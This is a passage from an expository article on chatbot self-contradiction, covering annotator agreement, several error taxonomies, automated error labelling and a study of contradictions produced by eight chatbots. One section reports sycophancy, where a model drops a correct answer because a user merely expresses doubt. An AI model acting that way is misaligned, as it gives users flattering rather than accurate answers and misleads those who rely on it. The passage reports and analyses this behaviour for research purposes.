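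Stray votes alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that no reply is ambiguous, that each worker recognizes a real contradiction 95 percent of the time, and that each wrongly flags a consistent reply 10 percent of the time. If every reply is a real contradiction, all three workers agree in 86 percent of the cases that at least one of them flags:

0.95³ / (1 − 0.05³) ≈ 0.86

If only one reply in five is a real contradiction, the figure drops to 41 percent:

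(0.2 × 0.95³ + 0.8 × 0.1³) / (0.2 × (1 − 0.05³) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.9³)) ≈ 0.41

Ambiguity probably still accounts for part of the gap. Sato and colleagues report that one of the three workers had dissented on 43.3 percent of the 4,378 contradictory replies that two detection programs both recognized. In the example with one real contradiction in five, that figure would be only about 22 percent. The 30.4 percent is good evidence that people often disagree about chatbots' apparent contradictions, but it does not estimate how many are ambiguous.

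### Whose reading should decide

When people disagree this much, any count of contradictions depends on how their votes are combined. In a pilot study, Sato and colleagues had ten workers judge each of 700 replies that seven chatbots gave to follow-up questions. At least one worker saw a contradiction in 238 replies, at least two in 101, at least three in 50 and at least four in 23. The contradiction rate was therefore 34 percent if one vote was enough and about 3 percent if four were required.

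Sato and colleagues argue that developers should suppress ambiguous cases too, because a reply can harm the conversation once a user perceives it as contradictory. This makes the user's reading decisive, which has some merit because outside judges have only the transcript. In *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026), a study of spontaneous conversations between people, annotators rated how necessary it was to answer questions. The paper notes that such judgments depend on shared context and intentions that a transcript does not show. A user who had just mentioned a second round of interviews to a friend might never notice the problem in Plato-2's reply.

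Users can misjudge whether a bot has contradicted itself. They may forget what it said earlier and miss a plain contradiction, or misremember it and object to a consistent reply. If their reaction determined what counts as an error, a contradiction that nobody noticed would not be one.

It seems best to ask separately whether a reply is a contradiction error and whether it caused trouble. Outside judges who can reread the whole conversation should answer the first question, and they should treat a reply as ambiguous if an ordinary reading reconciles it with the context. The answer to the second should depend on the user's reaction. An ambiguous reply can then cause trouble without being a contradiction, as might happen after the interview remark.

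In conversation, the user can ask what was meant. For *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (2024), annotators wrote questions that a listener might ask to clarify an inconsistency rather than complain about it. Here, the user could ask, "Was that for a second interview?" A human candidate's answer would report a fact. Plato-2 never had an interview, so it has no fact to report, but a "yes" would still commit it to one reading, which its later replies could follow or contradict.

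### Errors that resemble contradictions

Several other errors can look like contradictions or occur alongside them. The replies in the table are hypothetical. The bot has already said it grew up in Osaka and now lives in Tokyo, and the user has said they work as a nurse.

| Error | Reply with only that error | Similar reply that is a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Osaka is the capital of Japan." | "Osaka is a city I've never visited." |
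| Irrelevance, when the user asks whether the bot misses Osaka | "I've never been to Kyoto." | "I've never been to Osaka." |
| Repetition, when the user asks what Osaka was like | "I grew up in Osaka." | "I grew up in Kyoto." |
| Asking for what the user has already said | "What's your job?" | "Why don't you have a job?" |
| Misunderstanding, when the user asks whether the bot ever goes home, meaning Osaka | "Yes, every night after work." | "No, I've never left Osaka." |

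A hallucination is a false or baseless statement that a model presents as fact. It need not contradict anything else in the chat. For example, a chatbot that describes its childhood in Osaka has made that childhood up, but the user can enjoy hearing about it until the bot describes a different one.

An irrelevant reply fails to address what the user said. Zheng and colleagues removed such replies from CDCONV instead of labelling them as consistent or contradictory, which considerably affected some results. When they had PLATO answer questions about something the user had just said, annotators marked 22 percent of its replies as incoherent.

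Repetition is almost the opposite of contradiction, since the bot sticks to its earlier claim too closely. A bot that answered every question with "I grew up in Osaka" would never contradict itself, so a low contradiction rate is not enough to make a good chatbot.

A bot that asks for information it already has may have forgotten it, but it has not denied it. The bot that said it did not know when chrysanthemums bloom is a borderline case. If it had only asked, it would have implied the same ignorance without stating it, and the error would be better classified as forgetting. Shil and Samui also list "silent forgetting", which is leaving out something already established without acknowledging it, separately from contradiction.

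Misunderstandings are errors about what the other speaker meant, and they can make consistent statements look contradictory when a word has two meanings. A bot that says it is afraid of bats can later praise its new baseball bat without contradicting itself, because "bat" refers to a different thing each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction applies to the thing itself and not merely to the word for it.

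### Giving way without new evidence

A model that changes its answer when a user objects without new evidence is showing a form of what researchers call sycophancy. This is the error that most resembles a legitimate correction. In another example from Ma and colleagues, a model correctly identifies Brendan Canty as a musician. The user says, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" and the model replies that Canty is a poet.

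The model has changed its answer, as it did with the violin concerto, but this time the user only expressed doubt instead of supplying a reference note. The exchange is not a contradiction error, because the model has in effect withdrawn "musician" and its commitments are consistent. Its mistake was to withdraw a correct answer without good reason. If it called Canty a musician again a few turns later without comment, it would also have contradicted itself.

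A user's doubt can still carry some information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as moving towards a user's belief by more than its value as evidence justifies. It uses Bayes' rule as an ideal standard for how far a belief should move:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of an answer, which is odds of 9 to 1. If users object twice as often to wrong answers as to right ones, an objection lowers the odds to 9 to 2, or about 82 percent. The model should keep its answer, perhaps with a little less confidence. If a reference work is 100 times as likely to contradict a wrong answer as a right one, a contradiction lowers the odds to 9 to 100, or about 8 percent, and the model should change its answer.

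A developer who treats every reversal as an error may discourage corrections. When Ma and colleagues trained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it gave up correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points.

### A short test

When two statements seem to conflict, a reader can check four things:

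1. Are they about the same subject, such as the same person, object or event?
2. Do they concern the same time, and use their words in the same sense and under the same conditions?
3. Did the speaker assert, or clearly accept, both of them seriously?
4. Do both still stand, with neither withdrawn?

If the answer to all four is yes and the statements cannot reasonably both be true, the later one is a contradiction error. The stay-at-home mom with no kids meets every condition, assuming she wasn't joking. The first question can't be answered for Plato-2's reply, because the conversation doesn't show whether there was one interview or two.

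## How error taxonomies classify contradictions

An error taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting faulty utterances. Developers use taxonomies to count a system's errors and decide which to fix first. Counts of contradictions depend heavily on how the categories are defined. Some taxonomies have one or several categories specifically for contradictions. Others group contradictions with quite different errors, so the totals do not show how often a system contradicted itself.

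### Schemes based on human communication

Early taxonomies for dialogue systems borrowed from theories of how people talk to each other. The psychologist Herbert Clark distinguished four levels at which communication can fail, and Paek (2003) discussed how generally they apply to errors in dialogue systems. Suppose a caller asks a telephone system to book a table for two:

- Channel: the system does not pick up the caller's voice.
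- Signal: it picks up the voice but gets the words wrong.
- Intention: it gets the words right but misunderstands what the caller wants.
- Conversation: it understands the request but carries on reading out the opening hours.

Contradictions are hard to place in this scheme. If a bot says it is a stay-at-home mom and then says it has no kids, the user has received and understood both messages. The contradiction would therefore have to go at the conversation level, along with ignored requests and abrupt changes of topic. In *Towards Taxonomy of Errors in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues (2015) decided against using the four levels for chatbots because channel and signal errors rarely occur in typed chat.

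Dybkjær and colleagues (1996) started from Grice's maxims instead. Higashinaka and colleagues describe the scheme as having one category for violations of each group of maxims and three more for partner asymmetry, background knowledge and meta-communication. These three roughly cover how a machine differs from a human partner, what each side already knows, and talk about the conversation itself, such as a request to repeat something. The scheme worked well for the errors of a flight reservation system.

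In a task-oriented dialogue system, a contradiction would probably count as a violation of Grice's maxim of Quality. If the system gives two departure times for one flight, an annotator can check them against the timetable, but there is no equivalent record for a chatbot's claims about its job or favorite food.

Other researchers classified errors by the component that caused them, such as speech recognition or language generation. This helps developers when a system has separate components, but chatbots usually aren't so clearly divided.

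### The theory-driven taxonomy

Higashinaka and colleagues published the first taxonomy made for chatbots. They read replies that annotators had marked as breakdowns in the Japanese chats with the NTT Docomo system, along with the annotators' comments, and revised their categories until they settled on 16. Each category belongs to one of four scopes, which differ in how much an annotator has to read to see the error:

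- Utterance: the reply is faulty on its own, as in "I am good at raining."
- Response: the reply is faulty as a response to the user's latest utterance.
- Context: the reply does not fit the conversation further back.
- Environment: the reply conflicts with something outside the conversation, such as common sense or good manners.

For the response and context scopes, the researchers made one category for each group of Grice's maxims and added one more from observation:

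| Maxim | Response | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Excess or lack of information | Excess or lack of proposition |
| Quality | Non-understanding | Contradiction |
| Relation | No relevance | Non-relevant topic |
| Manner | Unclear intention | Unclear relation |
| (added) | Misunderstanding | Topic switch error |

A reply counts as a "contradiction" if it conflicts with something that either the system or the user has said. The taxonomy's example is a pair of remarks, one about shopping alone and the other about shopping with somebody. The definition seems to cover both self-contradictions and partner contradictions, but the labelling procedure put many partner contradictions in other categories.

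Annotators gave each faulty reply a single label. They checked the scopes in order, from utterance to environment, and stopped at the first that applied. The researchers recommended hiding the earlier conversation when checking the response scope. In one example, a user says they have been into video games lately, and the system asks, "Do you stay away from video games?" An annotator can see from the user's latest utterance alone that the question reverses what the user said, so they label the reply "non-understanding" and never reach the context categories.

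The label totals make it hard to tell how common contradictions were. Three annotators labelled 580 replies, producing 1,740 labels. "Contradiction" received 132 of them, or 7.6 percent. "Non-understanding" received 292, the most of any category, but it covers partner contradictions as well as other replies with false or inappropriate content. If half of its labels were for partner contradictions, the contradiction total would be 278, more than twice the reported figure. The labelling procedure could also hide self-contradictions, because a reply that contradicted the system's earlier words and ignored the user's question would count only as a response error.

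Agreement between annotators was also low. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 for the four scopes but only 0.24 for the 16 categories, and it fell to 0.10 in one of the ten batches of chats. Higashinaka and colleagues attributed the disagreement to overlap between the maxims. They noted that annotators had to guess how much the system had understood. One annotator might decide that an odd reply meant the system had misread the user, while another might decide that the system had ignored the user. Annotators confused "non-understanding" with "no relevance" most often. "Non-understanding" and "contradiction" were the eighth most confused of the 120 possible pairs.

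As a temporary fix, the researchers suggested merging the categories based on maxims into a single "cooperativeness error", which raised agreement between annotators (kappa) to 0.36. But contradictions would then share a category with vague, irrelevant and long-winded replies, so nobody could count them separately.

### The data-driven taxonomy

In *Fatal or not?*, from the same year, Higashinaka and colleagues let the categories emerge from what annotators had written. They took the 1,511 comments that explained full breakdowns in 100 of the chats and had a program group comments with similar vocabulary. They used a method called the Chinese restaurant process, which does not need to know the number of groups in advance. The name comes from an imaginary restaurant in which each new customer tends to choose a busy table but occasionally starts a new one. For each comment, the program weighs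 two options:

P(join group k) ∝ nₖ × P(words of the comment | group k)

P(start a new group) ∝ α × P(words of the comment | a new group)

Here nₖ is the number of comments already in group k, and α controls how readily new groups form. The researchers set α to 0.1, so a comment would normally start a new group only if its wording fitted none of the existing ones. After 10,000 rounds of sorting, the program had found 17 groups, which the researchers named by reading the comments and their most typical words.

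One group of comments was about contradictions. Its typical words included "doubtful", "change" and "previous". It was the sixth largest group, with 107 comments, or 7.1 percent of the total. The largest group, with 259 comments, contained complaints about general quality.

The researchers then combined their error groups into broader families. They placed contradiction, repetition and ignored questions in a family they called context awareness. This seems reasonable, since a system that loses track of the conversation could make all three errors.

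The 7.1 percent is close to the theory-driven scheme's 7.6 percent, and both come from chats with the same system, but the match could be a coincidence because the first is a share of comments and the second a share of labels. The program sorted comments by their wording, not by the errors themselves. If an annotator noticed a contradiction but wrote only "Strange answer", the comment would probably have gone into a different group. The contradiction group also doesn't separate cases in which the system contradicted itself from cases in which it contradicted the user.

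A taxonomy built this way can include only errors the system under study made. The Docomo system often produced replies that annotators couldn't follow, and the categories reflect this. A later system with different weaknesses might need different categories.

### The integrated taxonomy

To combine the strengths of both schemes, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, kept the four scopes, renamed "environment" to "society", and replaced the maxims with a simpler distinction. A reply violates form if it breaks a visible convention of conversation, such as answering a question with the kind of information it asks for. If the form is intact but something is still wrong, the reply violates content. This gives 17 types:

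| Scope | Violation of form | Violation of content |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Uninterpretable; grammatical error | Semantic error; wrong information |
| Response | Ignore question; ignore request; ignore proposal; ignore greeting | Ignore expectation |
| Context | Unclear intention; topic transition error; lack of information | Self-contradiction; contradiction; repetition |
| Society | Lack of sociality | Lack of common sense |

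Type I13 is self-contradiction. In the example, a system says that it has just joined a company in Nagoya. The user asks what kind of job it is, and the system replies, "I'm a house wife." The reply has the right form because it names an occupation, but its content is wrong because it contradicts what the system said earlier.

Type I14, "contradiction", in the integrated taxonomy covers partner contradictions. In the example, the system asks which of Japan's two baseball leagues the user likes. The user chooses the Central League, and the system replies, "Oh, you don't like central league." The theory-driven taxonomy would have classified this as "non-understanding", like the question about video games. The integrated taxonomy puts it in the context scope, even though the reply denies the statement immediately before it.

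The taxonomy classifies conflicts with outside facts separately from contradictions. A reply that says Bob Dylan was a member of the Beatles is "wrong information", an error within a single utterance, and one that says heat stroke is good shows "lack of common sense". The contradiction types, I13 and I14, cover only conflicts between utterances in the same conversation, so the taxonomy fits the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic contradictions fairly well.

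Annotators could also give a reply more than one label, so a reply that contradicts both speakers could count under both types, which was impossible in the theory-driven taxonomy. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues republished the integrated taxonomy in a 2022 journal article, *Classification of Utterances that Lead to Dialogue Breakdowns in Chat-oriented Dialogue Systems*.

### How well annotators agreed

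To compare the three taxonomies, Higashinaka and colleagues had the same two experts and ten crowd workers apply all of them to 599 replies from three older Japanese chatbots. At least half of 30 earlier judges had marked each reply as a breakdown or possible breakdown. The researchers first reduced the data-driven taxonomy from 17 types to 13 by dropping three that were hard to apply, such as "general quality", and merging two similar ones.

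Because annotators could choose several types, the researchers needed a version of kappa that gives credit for partial agreement. Each annotator has a total weight of 1 for each reply, which they divide equally among the types they choose. For two annotators with weights w and w′, agreement on one reply is:

Σ w × w′ / Σ ½(w² + w′²)

The sums run over all the error types. Suppose one annotator chooses only self-contradiction, and the other chooses both self-contradiction and contradiction. The first gives self-contradiction a weight of 1, and the second gives each type a weight of ½. The top of the fraction is 1 × ½ = ½, and the bottom is ½ × (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ¾, so their agreement is ½ ÷ ¾ = ⅔. Kappa then corrects the average for chance in the usual way.

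| Taxonomy | Types in the test | Kappa, experts | Kappa, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | 16 | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Data-driven | 13 | 0.362 | 0.427 |
| Integrated | 17 | 0.567 | 0.488 |

Both groups of annotators agreed most often when they used the integrated taxonomy, even though it had the most types and so the most ways to disagree. At least five of the ten crowd workers chose the same set of types for 507 of the 599 replies with the integrated taxonomy, compared with 347 with the data-driven taxonomy and 126 with the theory-driven one.

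Most of the improvement seems to come from asking annotators questions they can answer by looking at the reply. Under the theory-driven taxonomy, they had to decide whether the system had failed to understand a question or had an unclear intention. Under the integrated one, they could choose "ignore question" if the reply didn't contain the kind of answer the user had asked for. The new type "wrong information" also helped by covering replies that annotators had previously split among irrelevance, unclear relations and lack of common sense.

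None of these improvements has much to do with contradictions. The kappa values cover all the error types together, so they do not show how well annotators agreed on I13 or I14. The three main confusions that the researchers discuss all involve "unclear intention", and none involves contradictions. This is mildly reassuring, but contradictions were so rare in the test replies that even frequent disagreement about them would hardly have affected the total.

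The test also somewhat favored the integrated taxonomy, because its designers had developed it on other chats with the same three systems. One of these systems made "wrong information" errors so often that a type for them was bound to help. The researchers later applied the taxonomy to two neural chatbots, where contradictions were much more common, but did not report agreement on them.

### Contradictions in older and neural systems

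The two neural systems were Hobbyist, a Japanese version of BlenderBot, and ILYS-AOBA, which had a similar design but less training data. Their errors differed sharply from those of the older systems, which Higashinaka and colleagues abbreviate as DCM (the Docomo system), DIT and IRS. The table gives the share of error labels that went to selected types:

| Error type | DCM | DIT | IRS | Hobbyist | ILYS-AOBA |
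|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction (I13) | 2.3% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 27.2% | 12.0% |
| Contradiction of the partner (I14) | 2.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
| Ignore question | 24.4% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Unclear intention | 33.4% | 17.0% | 45.8% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| Wrong information | 0.2% | 56.5% | 0.1% | 30.0% | 18.1% |

Self-contradiction was a marginal error in the older systems but the second most common one in Hobbyist, just behind wrong information. Together, the two kinds of contradiction made up about 36 percent of Hobbyist's errors and 19 percent of ILYS-AOBA's, compared with 1 to 4 percent for the older systems.

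These figures come from only ten dialogues per neural system, so one talkative user or one badly confused chat could shift them considerably. Replies were also selected differently. A reply from an older system was included only if at least half of 30 judges saw a breakdown or possible breakdown, whereas for the neural systems the same two experts decided which replies were breakdowns and then labelled the errors.

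The table also gives each type of error as a share of all errors, so it doesn't show how often the systems made each one. Suppose an older bot makes 50 faulty replies in every 100 and a newer bot makes five, and one of each bot's faulty replies is a self-contradiction. The share of self-contradictions rises from 2 to 20 percent, although both bots contradict themselves equally often. Neural systems ignored far fewer questions, which by itself would have raised the share of every other error.

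The number of contradictions may also have increased. A bot that answers "What do you eat?" with "I like sports" says little about food that it could later contradict. Hobbyist gave more relevant answers, so it probably made more claims about itself. But having fewer other errors also raises the share that are contradictions, so the shares alone cannot confirm that contradictions became more frequent.

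The choice of taxonomy also affects how many errors are counted as contradictions. Contradictions made up 7.6 percent of the theory-driven labels for the Docomo system in 2015. Under the integrated taxonomy, the contradiction categories I13 and I14 together made up 4.3 percent for the same system. The chats and annotators were different, so the drop does not show that the system improved.

Hobbyist and ILYS-AOBA are now outdated, but their figures show that contradictions became relatively more prominent once chatbots could usually answer the question. This helps explain why later researchers gave contradictions more attention.

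### Where later taxonomies put a contradiction

Most later schemes for chatbots draw on the integrated taxonomy or resemble it, but not all of them have a category for contradictions. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) studied Chirpy Cardinal, a voice chatbot available to the public through Amazon's Alexa, and sorted the errors of its neural component into seven types: repetition, redundant questions, unclear replies, hallucination, ignoring the user, logical errors and insults.

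See and Manning classify self-contradictions as "logical errors", a category for replies that are broadly on topic but make an incorrect, unfounded or strange assumption. In their example, the bot says it has been feeling down and asks how the user feels. The user says "great" and returns the question, and the bot answers, "I'm doing great too." The category also includes asking whether the user's mother is a nurse for no apparent reason, and saying "I'm sorry to hear that" when the user plans to visit their grandmother. See and Manning found logical errors in 15 percent of a random sample of 100 bot utterances, but this figure doesn't separate contradictions from other logical errors.

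In this scheme, a reply is a hallucination if it assumes the user said something they didn't, or if the bot confuses itself with the user or responds to its own utterance. Zheng and colleagues would call the last two role confusion. A request for information the user has already given is a redundant question. These distinctions are useful, but they split the ways a bot can lose track of a conversation across three categories.

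"Logical error" was also the bot error on which annotators agreed least. Scott's pi, a measure of agreement between two annotators similar to kappa, was 0.17 for logical errors and 0.62 for repetition. The score for logical errors rose only to 0.27 when both annotators found the user's utterance clear. The category is broad and leaves a lot to judgment, since people differ about what makes a question strange.

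See and Manning may have had little need for a separate contradiction category. The neural component produced an average of only 2.75 utterances per discussion before another part of the system took over, so it had few chances to contradict itself. A separate category would be more useful in a taxonomy for long conversations.

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced ABC-Eval, a scheme that has four categories with "contradiction" in their names. Self contradiction and partner contradiction match types I13 and I14. A commonsense contradiction is a reply that misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge, and a fact contradiction is one that invents or misstates encyclopedic or expert knowledge.

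In one chat, BlenderBot 2 clearly contradicts itself when it says that it hasn't been to church in a long time, then says in its next reply that it doubts it has ever attended a church service. A remark about liking fish, especially dolphins, would be a commonsense contradiction, because dolphins aren't fish. A high rate of "contradictions" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind was counted.

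ABC-Eval's annotators answer a yes-or-no question about every bot reply in a conversation, whereas the integrated taxonomy classifies only replies that someone has marked as breakdowns. ABC-Eval can therefore measure the share of all replies that contain each error. In 400 conversations with four chatbots, Finch and colleagues found that self-contradictions, partner contradictions and redundant replies appeared in about 5 percent of replies overall, and commonsense contradictions in about 15 to 20 percent. Most of the neural bots' replies contained no contradiction, even if their errors were often contradictions.

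How the labels are divided into tasks also affects how well annotators agree. In their first pilot, Finch and colleagues asked annotators to keep track of four to nine labels at once. Agreement was only 0.18 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. They then split the work into smaller tasks with one to four related labels each. One task, for example, covered only self-contradiction, partner contradiction and redundancy. Agreement rose to 0.49. Part of the gain came from having more graduate students among the annotators, but agreement among graduate students alone also rose, from 0.39 to 0.50. The low kappas of earlier taxonomies may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of keeping 16 or 17 definitions in mind.

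This table compares the schemes by where each puts three kinds of conflict. Some of the entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | Conflict with the bot's own words | Conflict with the user's words | Conflict with outside facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Contradiction | Non-understanding if it denies the latest utterance, otherwise contradiction | Lack of common sense |
| Data-driven | Contradiction | Contradiction | Violation of common sense |
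| Integrated | Self-contradiction | Contradiction | Wrong information or lack of common sense |
| See and Manning | Logical error | Hallucination or logical error | Logical error |
| ABC-Eval | Self contradiction | Partner contradiction | Commonsense contradiction or fact contradiction |

### Automated classification

*ChatChecker*, a more recent framework that uses language models to test dialogue systems, labels errors automatically with an adapted version of the integrated taxonomy. A contradiction presumably still goes under I13 or I14. The framework adds nine error types for task-oriented systems, such as failing to update information or to resolve a request outside the system's domain.

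GPT-4o had limited success applying these categories to 2,200 faulty replies in Japanese. It chose exactly the same set of error types as human annotators for 18.8 percent of the replies, and at least one matching type for 53.4 percent. It chose 1.68 types per reply on average, compared with 1.12 in the human labels. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, which required the model to list every type that fitted but allowed human annotators only one label in some cases. GPT-4o is also an old model, so a current one might do better.

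Any fixed list of categories can miss new kinds of error, as the data-driven taxonomy showed. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) tried to solve this with a program that groups similar errors and checks whether each group matches a known type. If a group doesn't match, a language model names and defines a new type. This resembles the clustering of comments in *Fatal or not?*, but the program works from the dialogues and their summaries, and researchers don't have to name the groups.

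Petrak and colleagues tested the program on three collections of faulty dialogues. Only the one based on ABC-Eval has labels for self-contradictions and partner contradictions, which account for 18 and 10 of its 394 errors. The other two have labels such as "factually incorrect", "topic transition error" and "coherence", but none specifically for contradictions. In the largest collection, a self-contradiction would most likely go under "coherence", which has over 5,000 examples.

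In some runs, the researchers withheld self-contradiction or partner contradiction from the known error types to see whether the program could discover it. But the test set contained only two self-contradictions and one partner contradiction, so the program's overall success is almost no evidence of whether it could discover contradictions without a definition.

Without sorting errors into categories, *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a task-oriented dialogue will eventually fail. One of the signals it uses is a "conflict count", which is based on changes to recorded details, such as the area in which the user wants a hotel, and is not a tally of contradictions. The count rises when a detail changes and the user's latest utterance is sufficiently different in meaning from the old value.

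For example, the conflict count goes up by one when a user asks for a hotel in the north and then says they would prefer the south. By the standard for changes of mind, this is an announced revision rather than a contradiction error, and it was made by the user, not the system. If the system confirmed a hotel in the north and then described it as being in the south, the count would go up only if the recorded details also changed. Frequent revisions may well help predict failure, but the conflict count isn't evidence about contradictory replies.

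### One reply under four schemes

One of the chats behind the theory-driven taxonomy shows how much the choice of taxonomy can matter. A user complained that their company did not allow air-conditioning in the morning, and the system replied that "air-conditioners really work" there. The user agreed that they worked in the daytime and said the office needed them because it had many PCs. The system then said, "They don't work."

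If "they" means the air-conditioners, the reply contradicts both the user's latest utterance and the system's own previous one. The four schemes would probably treat it as follows:

| Scheme | Label | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Non-understanding | That the reply is a contradiction, and that the system also contradicted itself |
| See and Manning | Logical error | That the reply is a contradiction, and whose words it contradicts |
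| Integrated | Self-contradiction and contradiction, with half the weight each | Which earlier utterances it contradicts |
| ABC-Eval | Self contradiction and partner contradiction, each counted in full | Which earlier utterances it contradicts, and whether the user could easily continue |

The integrated taxonomy and ABC-Eval both record the two contradictions, but Higashinaka and colleagues applied their labels only to replies that annotators had already judged to be breakdowns or possible breakdowns. If most annotators had found "They don't work" easy to respond to, it would not have been counted. Their data can therefore show what share of breakdowns involve contradictions, but not what share of contradictions lead to breakdowns. Measuring the latter requires labels for harmless contradictions too, which ABC-Eval provides.

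The system may also have meant the PCs, which would fit its next remark, that PCs are not user-friendly. In that case, the reply contradicts nothing, but the user cannot tell what "they" refers to. The reply would then count as "lack of information" in the integrated taxonomy and as unclear in See and Manning's scheme. The user took "they" to mean the air-conditioners and answered, "Really? Ours are fine here."

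## When neural systems contradict themselves

A neural chatbot can contradict something it said moments earlier. The conversations in CDCONV are just two turns long, yet the chatbots often gave conflicting answers when a user asked the same question twice. Limited input length can't have caused this, because the first answer was still in their input.

### Proposed causes

Four explanations come up repeatedly:

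- Many speakers: a chatbot learns to predict what someone might plausibly say next from conversations between people with different jobs, homes and tastes.
- No record of commitments: the system keeps no list of its own claims, so nothing forces a new reply to agree with an old one.
- Confusion over who said what: the model receives both sides of the conversation as one text, and may treat the user's job or weekend as its own.
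- Lost or neglected context: a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the start of a long conversation may drop out of its input. Remarks that remain may still have too little influence on the reply.

In 2024, Wen and colleagues suggested that contradictions arise from weak links to earlier utterances and limited context length, and that a model's size probably matters too, though not in a simple way. They called these ideas conjectures and noted that there was little research to draw on. Other researchers have tested the effect of training fairly directly, but the evidence on the remaining explanations is patchier.

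### A collection of 10,503 contradictions

The most detailed evidence on older systems comes from Sato and colleagues, who wanted to collect many contradictions that chatbots had produced themselves. To find prompts likely to provoke such contradictions, they read 50 contradictory replies from Nie and colleagues' chats between people and bots. Half of the replies answered a follow-up question, which asks for more about something the other speaker has said.

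To find more such questions, they searched a set of written conversations between acquaintances with a score called FQness. It compares how probable a question is in two edited versions of the same conversation:

FQness = P(u_q | C without u_q and C_mid) / P(u_q | C without u_q and r)

Here C is the conversation, and u_q is its last utterance, which contains the question. The earlier statement is r, and C_mid is everything said between the utterance containing r and the question. The numerator leaves out C_mid, and the denominator leaves out r. If the question follows up on r, it should remain probable without C_mid but become much less probable without r, so the ratio will be high.

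In the conversation about the ballet injury, the speakers discuss the pain before speaker B asks whether A practices often. BlenderBot supplied the probabilities used to calculate FQness. If B's question had a probability of one in a million without the talk about pain, and one in 100 million without the mention of ballet, FQness would be 100. For "How are you?", the two probabilities would be similar and FQness would be close to 1.

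Sato and colleagues kept the 4,350 highest-scoring excerpts from about 59,000 that ended in a question. In 3,250 of these, the statement was in the utterance just before the question. It was three utterances back in 1,000 and five back in 100.

Their pilot study showed that the score helped. The table gives the share of replies in which at least two of the ten judges saw a contradiction:

| Distance from statement to question | Random questions | Questions with high FQness |
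|---|---|---|
| 1 utterance | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| 3 utterances | 11.0% | 20.1% |
| 5 utterances | 5.7% | 14.3% |

The rates don't rise steadily with distance. This is some evidence that lost context was not the main problem in short conversations, but five utterances is too short a distance to draw conclusions about longer ones.

For the full collection, eight models each answered every question, and three judges compared each answer with the earlier statement. The judges had all passed a test of 21 obvious cases with at most one mistake. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.41 and 0.47. They labeled 10,503 replies contradictory and 17,271 consistent. About a fifth of the answers received neither label because exactly one judge saw a contradiction.

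The 38 percent rate applies only to answers selected as likely contradictions. Sato and colleagues chose questions that tend to provoke contradictions, then had a detection program choose the most suspicious of 100 candidate answers from each model. Contradictions were much rarer in ordinary use. In their 200 chats with EVA and PLATO, Zheng and colleagues found roughly one per conversation of about 30 turns.

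The differences between models are more informative than the overall level, since all eight went through the same selection:

| Model | Contradictory | Consistent | Contradictory share of labelled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato-2 | 1,074 | 2,444 | 31% |
| Plato-XL | 1,176 | 2,278 | 34% |
| BlenderBot 1 (3 billion parameters) | 1,667 | 1,665 | 50% |
| BlenderBot 2 (3 billion) | 1,956 | 1,413 | 58% |
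| BlenderBot 3 (3 billion) | 1,860 | 1,507 | 55% |
| BlenderBot 3 (30 billion) | 1,160 | 2,285 | 34% |
| Opt-66B (66 billion) | 1,497 | 1,994 | 43% |
| ChatGPT | 113 | 3,685 | 3% |

The larger BlenderBot 3 did much better than the smaller one, but Opt-66B did worse than the larger BlenderBot despite having twice as many parameters. This fits Wen and colleagues' guess that size matters but not in a simple way.

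ChatGPT's 3 percent probably reflects a real improvement, though the method may exaggerate it. The researchers had the models draw only from the most likely words at each step. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to one wording, its 100 candidates will be nearly identical, and the detection program will have few contradictions to find.

### What the contradictory replies had in common

Some replies contradicted themselves as well as the earlier conversation. In one, Opt-66B said it had been to a place in a country it also said it had never visited. One of the researchers looked for such replies among 50 contradictory ones from each of the eight models. Seven models had at least four, and the smaller BlenderBot 3 had twelve. There were none among ChatGPT's replies or among 200 contradictory replies written by people.

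The comparison with people is less striking because Nie and colleagues had asked those writers to contradict an earlier utterance, and someone doing that on purpose has no reason to contradict themselves within the reply too. A plausible reason the chatbots do so is that they generate replies word by word. Once a model has produced "I've been to this place before", it can't delete those words, but the context still makes it likely that the rest of the reply will describe somewhere new. Sato and colleagues did not test this explanation.

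The researchers also tested whether some types of question provoked more contradictions than others. A program labelled each question by type, and the researchers counted how many of the eight models contradicted themselves in response. Declarative yes-no questions, which have the form of a statement, such as "So you do ballet?", provoked the most. In the 193 contexts with such a question, an average of 2.77 models (35 percent) contradicted themselves, compared with 2.41 (30 percent) in the rest. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognize these questions as requests to repeat earlier information.

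Questions containing "how" drew contradictions 33 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for other questions. The rate was 31 percent when the questioner also stated a fact about themselves and 30 percent when they didn't. Sato and colleagues think the models sometimes mistook the partner's statement for their own, as when Plato-2 said it had enjoyed "the cold rain" that only the other speaker had seen.

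That example is clear, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak support for a general cause. All three differences were statistically significant, but the researchers were choosing among dozens of question types and many possible words, so some small differences could appear by chance. Even the largest difference means that a model would contradict itself about once more when answering 20 declarative questions than when answering 20 other questions.

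### Short replies and repeated questions

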